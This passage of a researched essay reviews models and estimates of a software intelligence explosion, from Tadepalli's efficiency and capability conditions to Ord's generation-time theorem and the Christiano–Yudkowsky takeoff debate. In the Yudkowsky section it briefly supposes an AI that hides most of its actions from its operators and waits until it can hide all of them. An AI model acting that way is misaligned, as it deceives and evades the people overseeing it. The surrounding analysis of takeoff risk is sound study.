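A hundredfold increase in AI labour adds almost nothing in the top row, because people still have to do half of the tasks. Raising the share of automated tasks from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing in the first column of results, because there isn't enough AI labour for all of them. When both increase, output rises from 3.6 times the human level to 926 times.

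### The condition for an explosion

Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as a lasting acceleration in which the growth rate of technology keeps rising as technology advances, with staff and hardware held fixed. In this model, that also means technology would reach infinity at a finite date.

To see when this happens, suppose technology improves by 1 percent. AI labour rises by η percent. The share of work left to people shrinks by μ percent, which raises the limit on research output by μ/(1 − σ) percent. In the long run, research output rises by whichever of these two percentages is smaller. Duplicated effort then reduces the benefit by a factor of λ, while new ideas have become β percent harder to find. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

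- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour multiplies, but the tasks left to people take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine how fast it proceeds. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but a laboratory has too few automated researchers to do it all.

Dividing each left side by its right side gives two returns, r_E for efficiency and r_C for capability. Both must be above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates or slows. The efficiency return is a version of the returns to research effort, r.

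In this model, the share of AI research left to people keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it. An explosion can still happen, depending on how fast that share shrinks compared with how fast ideas get harder to find.

### What recent data imply

Nobody can observe A directly, but Tadepalli shows that the returns also equal ratios of growth rates that people can estimate. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. The capability return is the rate at which the human share shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research input.

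The human share is harder to estimate. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work remains beyond the horizon. The table gives the inputs, with growth rates converted into doublings per year.

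| Input | Main estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 1.3 doublings a year | 0.6 to 2.9 | Four studies of the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance |
| Growth in research staff | 1.2 doublings a year | 0.9 to 1.7 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 2.8 doublings a year | 2.3 to 3.4 | METR's tests since 2023 |
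| Share of that growth due to software | 46% | 31 to 71% | A comparison with the growth of training compute |
| Cut in the work left to people at each doubling of the horizon | 60% | 30 to 73% | The lengths of METR's longer tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Models of the wider economy |

The main estimates put the efficiency return at 1.07, barely above the threshold, and the capability return at about 3.5. These values produce an explosion, but lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would prevent it.

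Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of them and the capability condition in 85 percent. An explosion occurred in the 49 percent where both held. Too little efficiency growth was the only obstacle in another 37 percent, and too little capability growth in 7 percent. The 49 percent figure describes how often a simple model produces an explosion when its inputs span the published estimates, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

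In the simulations, the rate of efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 percent. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the trend in METR's time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty, since capability usually grows fast enough anyway.

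The four studies of efficiency give estimates that differ by a factor of 13. Tadepalli gives half of the weight to a study of how quickly the cost of running models fell for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That study alone would put the efficiency return at about 1.36. Some of the same researchers also retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and concluded that almost all of the measured gains depended on using more computing power. Only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years was independent of scale, which implies an efficiency return of about 0.1. This lower figure deserves more attention than its one-sixth weight suggests, because gains that appear only at larger scales may not occur if the hardware stays fixed during a software intelligence explosion.

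The estimated capability return of 3.5 is less certain than it looks. It is based on METR's 15 tasks with measured lengths above four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, and Tadepalli extends the pattern to projects that last months. If every task is a strict bottleneck and the other inputs are unchanged, the formula still gives a return of about 1.35. But if each doubling of the horizon also removes only 30 percent of the remaining human work, the return drops to about 0.54.

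Figures from Anthropic allow a rough check of Tadepalli's main estimates. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The remaining share therefore fell from 99 to 74 percent, while Tadepalli's estimates imply a fall to about 35 percent over the same five months. Using Anthropic's slower rate in the formula gives a capability return of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

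Two figures from one company aren't conclusive. A company may let AI do less on its own than the AI is capable of, and Tadepalli's assumption about task lengths applies only to the longer tasks, which may come later. But the check suggests that the benchmark trend could overstate how quickly a real laboratory hands over its work to AI, which would make the capability condition less safe to assume than the simulations imply.

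### Adding hardware and the rest of the economy

Tadepalli holds hardware fixed because it takes longer to build than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets hardware grow too. In the model, progress in one field of research helps the others, so better AI software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

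*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their paper, explains that in the paper's simplest result, automating 13 percent of the tasks in every sector is enough to bring on an explosion. Automating 8 percent would double steady growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods.

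These thresholds assume σ = 1, so the tasks left to people never impose a limit. If every task were a strict bottleneck, automating 13 percent of the work could raise output by at most 15 percent. They make the same assumption when they estimate that fully automated software research, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, could produce a singularity within six years. They add that explosive growth could still take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough to produce it.

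When they include bottlenecks, adding more AI workers helps less and less, an effect they call endogenous dampening. But they find that AI can overcome this if it takes over new tasks fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, in which how fast the automated share of tasks grows matters more than its current size.

The two models differ more over the supply of AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, AI labour can grow only through greater efficiency, so slow efficiency growth rules out an explosion. In Davidson and colleagues' model, companies can also buy more chips, which could keep the loop going when efficiency growth is too slow. That route takes longer because someone has to build the factories, data centres and power supplies.

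Chan, Winter and colleagues cite this work as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. Two of its four authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, also co-wrote the citing paper, so the agreement is not independent support. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

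### How much human work would premise 2 need?

These models make premise 2 more precise. If an intelligence explosion requires research to move ten times faster, and AI labour is unlimited, premise 2 holds only when the tasks that need a robust general model make up a large enough share of AI research. The table shows how large that share must be, depending on σ and on how well extra research adds up.

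| Elasticity of substitution | Doubling research output doubles the pace (λ = 1) | Doubling research output raises the pace by 41 percent (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (strict bottlenecks) | 10% | 1% |
| σ = 0.5 | 32% | 10% |
| σ = 0.61 | 41% | 17% |

For example, if choosing experiments and making similar judgments take up 5 percent of researchers' time, these tasks would keep the pace below tenfold only in the top right case. With a limited supply of AI labour, smaller shares would be enough. A defender of premise 2 can therefore make a reasonable case, but besides pointing to a few things AI can't do, they have to argue that those tasks are hard to replace and that extra research soon becomes repetitive.

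Missing abilities limit the speed at any moment, but each advance that fills a gap raises the limit, so the defender also has to argue that the share of work left to people won't shrink. On Tadepalli's main estimates, a laboratory that leaves half of its work to people would leave only 1.3 percent after four more doublings of the time horizon. Those doublings would take about 17 months at the trend since 2023. Even with strict bottlenecks, the limit on research output would rise from 2 times the human level to about 76 times.

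This result depends on AI continuing to take over the tasks left to people. Tadepalli ranks tasks only by how long people take to do them, so a growing time horizon eventually covers every task. But AI may remain unable to do some short tasks. A senior researcher may need only an hour to see that an experiment measures the wrong thing, and current models are poor at such judgments even though they can finish week-long tasks. If 2 percent of the work stays with people permanently, strict bottlenecks limit research output to 50 times the human level. Progress then can't accelerate forever, so there is no explosion by Tadepalli's definition, but years of advances could still arrive within months before the rising difficulty of finding new ideas slowed them.

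Tadepalli also assumes that any researcher can do any of the remaining tasks equally well. The limits would be lower if some couldn't, as with the 900 researchers who can't choose experiments. The model also doesn't separately account for AI that chooses research directions far better than the best people do, which could raise the limits. Some forecasters expect this ability to drive an explosion.

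Like most such models, this one assumes that doubling research output always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a laboratory has a thousand researchers or a billion. An article from the research group Epoch AI calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into separate useful tasks and recombine the results. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though possibly a later one.

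Finally, Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out any shortage of the computing power they would need for experiments. In a note from METR (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* list this shortage among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, along with limits on data and the possibility that AI gains skills useful only for research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

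## Diminishing returns and generation time: whether progress runs away

If AI took over every task in AI research, the speed of human work would no longer limit progress. Progress could still slow, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Whether it accelerates depends on which grows faster: the amount of research AI systems can do, or the amount each further improvement requires.

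### The growth equation

Most models of this race start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. In the version that Ord discusses, A stands for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. A rises at the speed

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ sets the overall pace. As in Tadepalli's model, λ measures how well parallel research adds up and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

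With a fixed staff of human researchers, L stays the same while A rises, so the percentage growth of A keeps falling for any β above zero. Full automation breaks this pattern because better software enlarges the workforce. If a laboratory devotes computing power C to running AI researchers, its labour is L = C · A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

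(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

In a software intelligence explosion, C stays fixed, so the growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three invented cases in which the first doubling takes twelve months.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
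| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 5th doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10th doubling | 2.5 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 6.3 years. In the last case, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

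Even a loop that slows down could fit years of progress into months if automation began with a large jump in labour. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, as in the last column, and automation multiplies research labour a hundredfold. The pace rises tenfold, so the first doubling takes about five weeks and the first five doublings take less than nine months in total. Progress then slows, but it doesn't return to the old pace until software is ten thousand times as efficient.

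Chan, Winter and colleagues give a reason to take such a jump seriously. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, or somewhere between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than current models do.

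### Two definitions of r

Researchers usually combine λ and β into a single number, r, but not always in the same way. Chan, Winter and colleagues define r as λ/β, as most recent work on AI does. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the full equation. Under both definitions, r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so they give the same answer about whether progress accelerates.

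λ/β and Ord's r are not comparable. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, λ/β is 5 but Ord's r is 1.8. From here on, r means λ/β.

Two loops with the same ratio r can accelerate on very different timetables, because how much each doubling shortens depends on the difference between λ and β.

### Estimates from the history of AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and progress by how quickly software became more efficient. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

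The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its low end is just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would slow.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in language models owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also note that they had to assume a constant rate of software progress in each field because they had only an average.

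They therefore tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. On their figures, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. Computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and staff get the rest. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Counting academic research too would probably raise r, because universities' staff and computing power have grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

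Chan, Winter and colleagues turned the estimates based on papers into a timetable. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

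A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. When researchers get in each other's way, λ should be 1 or less. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the problem and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent, but the timetable depends on the exponents themselves. If r stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast with a λ of 1, and about 44 months with a λ of 0.5.

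The original figures also imply that software quality would reach infinity about two months after the pace became tenfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that such equations break down in the limit, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. The 17 months is therefore best read as the result of the growth equation alone. It excludes any initial jump in labour, which would shorten the time, and any shortage of computing power or data, which would lengthen it.

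### Computing power for experiments

The growth equation, like Tadepalli's model, leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction assumes that extra labour can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the contribution of research inputs and labour for the rest, r falls to a third of its earlier value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models, 3.21, falls to 1.07.

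That correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour readily replaces computing power. But their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and there the two inputs are such strong complements that extra labour alone soon achieves little.

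The disagreement is about how much small experiments can show about large models. Suppose a laboratory finds an algorithm that trains a model equally well with half the computing power. If small models are a good guide to large ones, the laboratory can now run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But if only models close to the best are a good guide, the gain disappears, because the algorithm also improves the laboratory's best models. Its experiments then have to reach a higher standard, which takes as much computing power as before.

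Even if a shortage of computing power limits the pace of progress, that limit may be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. Progress would not run away to infinity, but at its fastest a laboratory would do in one year the research that used to take about 30.

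Automated researchers might get round the shortage of computing power in several ways. Researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might make better predictions. They might also choose experiments and methods that need less computing power, or improve algorithms by reasoning alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues list all these possibilities, and say the evidence on whether the shortage would prevent an explosion is mixed.

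Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests, and Ho and Whitfill doubt the results would resolve the whole question.

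Much of the disagreement about r comes from the choice of inputs, as the next table shows. The last row is based on the retraining study that Tadepalli used for the lowest estimate of efficiency growth.

| What goes into the estimate | r |
|---|---|
| Published papers in three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | about 0.96 |
| Published papers, corrected for fixed computing power | 0.4 to 0.63 |
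| OpenAI's staff and computing power, with the same correction | about 0.32 |
| Only the efficiency gains that don't depend on scale | about 0.1 |

In the lower rows, the loop is far too weak to run away. Naam (2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, describes it in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) as arguing that no explosion is imminent.

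The gap Naam describes between benchmarks and companies' real tasks lowers r only if it widens as models improve, because AI labour then grows more slowly than A. If AI labour is always worth a tenth of what benchmarks suggest, progress starts more slowly but r is unchanged.

Some errors could also make the published estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

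### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) makes a broader philosophical case against the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth so often levels off. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated population growth and predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The projections that Thorstad cites have it leveling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

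Thorstad expects the same of AI mainly because good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the transistors on a chip roughly every two years, but by 2014 each doubling required eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971.

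These figures show that β is above zero, but progress can still run away if λ is larger than β. The figures for chips suggest a high r. In 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore sustained about five doublings of transistors, which makes r about 5. The figure for labour alone would be lower, because the effort includes spending on equipment. Even so, if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply.

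Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional point multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. Linear progress in rating points is therefore exponential progress in odds, but neither scale measures how much faster a better AI would make AI research.

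Thorstad's objections to the arguments *for* an explosion are stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent machine. He gave the example of Alan Turing, whose small advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high through many cycles. It is also doubtful that Turing's advantage as a designer was small.

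Nick Bostrom's model of the fastest growth assumes that roughly constant effort would double a system's ability every 18 months. In Jones's equation, this means β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find. Bostrom based the assumption partly on the history of chips, but effort in that field rose eighteenfold.

The objection to relying on one moment in history also applies to r, since an r above 1 in the past does not guarantee an r above 1 later. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. But an explosion requires r to stay high only for a limited time, which in the 17-month projection lasts until software has improved about 500-fold.

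### Data and training runs

More efficient software may not help if laboratories run out of data to train it on. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, systems already avoid much of this problem by practising on tasks that a computer can check.

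No one knows how much of past software progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill say they might think an explosion less likely if most of it did. They add that AI systems could improve data themselves, for example by filtering it or inventing more varied problems.

Training also takes time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and extra researchers don't make a run finish sooner. That is hard to reconcile with the 17-month projection, in which software quality is doubling about every two weeks by the end. A three-month run would then span nearly seven doublings, so each new model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last to keep up.

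Laboratories can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model with further training and better tools, instead of starting again. More efficient training methods would also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

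### Generation time

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain in software immediately speeding up the search for the next one. In reality, an AI system has to finish an improvement before its successor can use it. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, where the volume jumps each time the sound travels round the loop. If the microphone were 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the jumps would come about a tenth of a second apart.

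Ord proves a theorem about when such a process can reach a vertical asymptote, meaning that A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the generation times, one for each trip round the loop, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on for the gains. An asymptote occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

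The proof has two cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite too. If the times have a finite sum, infinitely many generations fit within that finite time, and gains that grow without limit carry A past every level.

The classic example comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI who described it in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on these computers take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

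2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, less than a day and a half of the four years remains and computers are 1,024 times as fast. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this the most compelling argument for expecting a singularity, here meaning infinite change in finite time. But the example assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work, which was not true of chips, and that factories can build new machines in ever shorter times.

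A minimum generation time prevents computing speed from becoming infinite. Suppose no doubling can take less than one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Speed then doubles twelve times a year, which makes computers about 4,000 times as fast each year, compared with about 1.4 times under the old trend.

Generation times also have to shrink quickly enough for there to be an asymptote. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the times approach zero but their sum has no limit. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but there is no asymptote, however much each generation adds. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the sum is finite, and there is an asymptote as long as the gains add up without limit, even if they steadily shrink.

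In that second case, however, the asymptote comes only after about a hundred years, by which time the first loop could have transformed the world many times over. Ord's theorem rules out one shape of curve, but we can infer little from it about how long superintelligence would take.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to almost nothing. In AI research, rewriting the software that gives a model its tools may take seconds, but designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of the work, so they would probably run out if everything else stayed the same. Eth and Davidson considered a system that keeps shortening its own training, but they didn't suggest that it could do so forever.

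Growth can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote, and Ord regards this as the default outcome when progress accelerates. An AI system that improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would have a rising growth rate, but it would never reach infinity in a finite time if the pattern continued.

Ord also concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without knowing the form of the growth equation. This agrees with Thorstad's point that high returns at one time are weak evidence of high returns later. But Ord's conclusion applies to sceptics too, because a period with r below 1 doesn't prove that progress would keep slowing. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show how much shorter the loop is getting.

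### Ord's phases

Putting these limits together, Ord describes a plausible explosion as a series of phases:

0. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
2. Generation times reach their minimum. Progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
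3. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress levels off.

The limit in the last phase might be the best that AI can achieve with silicon chips, neural networks or the available data, and each of these limits could be far below what a better technology would allow. The second phase assumes that each generation multiplies ability by a constant factor. If each adds only a constant amount, growth becomes linear once generation times stop falling.

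The difference between the initial pace and the pace in phase 2 matters most for whether people could keep up, because even a constant tenfold pace would be fast enough for an explosion.

### Runaway efficiency without general ability

In most of these models A measures efficiency, so runaway progress would increase the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run or the speed at which they work. Ord prefers to call this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill make the same point with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely keep to a subject for a page. They say that infinitely many copies of it would arguably have little effect on the world.

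Speed and intelligence are hard to separate completely. Hutter points out that if a computer ran an agent and its whole simulated world twice as fast, the agent would make exactly the same decisions. If only the agent ran faster, it would have more time to think about each observation and might decide better. But there can be a limit to how much extra thinking helps. A player who has mastered noughts and crosses won't play better after thinking a thousand times as long. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it is so hard to calculate that players can keep getting closer to it.

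A measure of ability can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. A system that gets 99 percent of tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right makes a mistake about once in 1,000. At 100 percent the interval is infinite, but the system has only become perfect at those tasks. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, and a system could reach it while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning.

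Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make a system trained by current methods excel at work whose quality no clear rule can measure. Unlimited efficiency might leave large gaps in ability for the same reason. AI could then be better than anyone at improving training algorithms, run in enormous numbers, and still fall short of people at other work.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) challenges the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A laboratory that judges every new model by its coding and research scores could keep raising those scores for a long time without much improvement in anything they don't measure.

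But automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, not just cheaper to run, and presumably would whenever that helped more. Ord therefore treats the efficiency models as something like a lower bound on what an explosion could achieve. Millions of capable researchers might discover how to train a model to have good judgment, or to learn a new field from a few examples. The growth equation can't show whether they would succeed, because it has no term for the breadth of what an AI system can do.

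## Order and pace: whether needing AGI first makes the rise slow

If premise 2 is right, no intelligence explosion can start until somebody has built a robust general model. Whether superintelligence then comes slowly depends on how suddenly that model arrives and how quickly capabilities grow afterwards. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, calls a jump from unimpressive systems to AGI "sudden emergence" and a rapid rise from AGI to something far more capable an "explosive aftermath". People who talk of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which one they mean, according to *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry on the term.

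Premise 3, that people acquire the robust model gradually, rules out only the model's sudden emergence. Conclusion B, that superintelligence emerges slowly, also requires that no explosion follow. Some of the people who expect the fastest rise accept that general ability has to come first, but they think nearly everything else will be ready when it arrives.

### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for gradual emergence in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already changed enormously.

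Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now.

The history of most technologies supports the first premise. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that a technology usually combines many small innovations and works fairly well without some of them. The arquebus, an early gun, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower and less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later. Heavier-than-air flight arrived much more abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and partly because there is little between flying and not flying. The first reason hardly applies to AI, which attracts enormous investment.

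Yudkowsky answered Christiano almost line by line in *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021). He accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before the final system, but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. A system built on 19 of 20 crucial insights may have much less than 95 percent of the final system's ability. Greater ability may also have little effect until it passes some threshold in the outside world. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval takes most of the time. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait to act until it could hide all of them.

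His best example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, a single starting neutron produces 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, as long as k is below 1. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999, with no limit once k reaches 1. The output therefore didn't rise smoothly, even though the physicists raised k smoothly.

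The reactor example also supports Christiano's view, because the neutron count climbed steeply before the pile went critical, and the physicists used the count to predict when that would happen. If AI research works similarly, people could get a warning by measuring how much each improvement contributes to the next.

The two also disagree about human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build power stations, whereas AI developers aim for useful systems, so usefulness should grow more smoothly. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, adds that our success may owe more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that a few genetic changes evidently opened up many new fields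 at once, so such changes must exist, and AI researchers might come across one. Human evolution shows that a jump is possible, but one case isn't enough to estimate how likely researchers are to make one before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

Even the gradual view predicts a fairly fast rise. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano expects the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, not decades, and gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) describes a similar forecast by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander compares this rise to the face of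 Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

### How often technologies jump

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts searched 38 trends in the history of technology for sudden jumps. It found at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of the trends, and at least one worth a hundred or more years in 15. The record for the longest bridge span made eight jumps of over ten years, and AI Impacts estimates that argon flashes advanced the brightness of artificial light by about a thousand years' worth of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events that clearly broke with the past trend and were each worth more than a century of progress.

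These figures overstate how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts began with cases that somebody had suggested might be discontinuous. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies and reports apparently big discontinuities in 12. If closer study confirmed a third of those, large and clear jumps would have occurred in 4 of the 50, or 8 percent.

AI Impacts concluded in 2018 that none of the arguments it had seen were convincing reasons to expect sudden jumps more often in AI than in other technologies, though it considered the question open. One of its reasons is economic. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly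 jump. This reasoning works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance.

A low rate of discontinuities is also less reassuring for AI than for bridges, because AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, by the Google DeepMind estimate, so a jump equal to three years of progress would multiply it by a thousand. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate discontinuity, which requires a jump of at least ten years.

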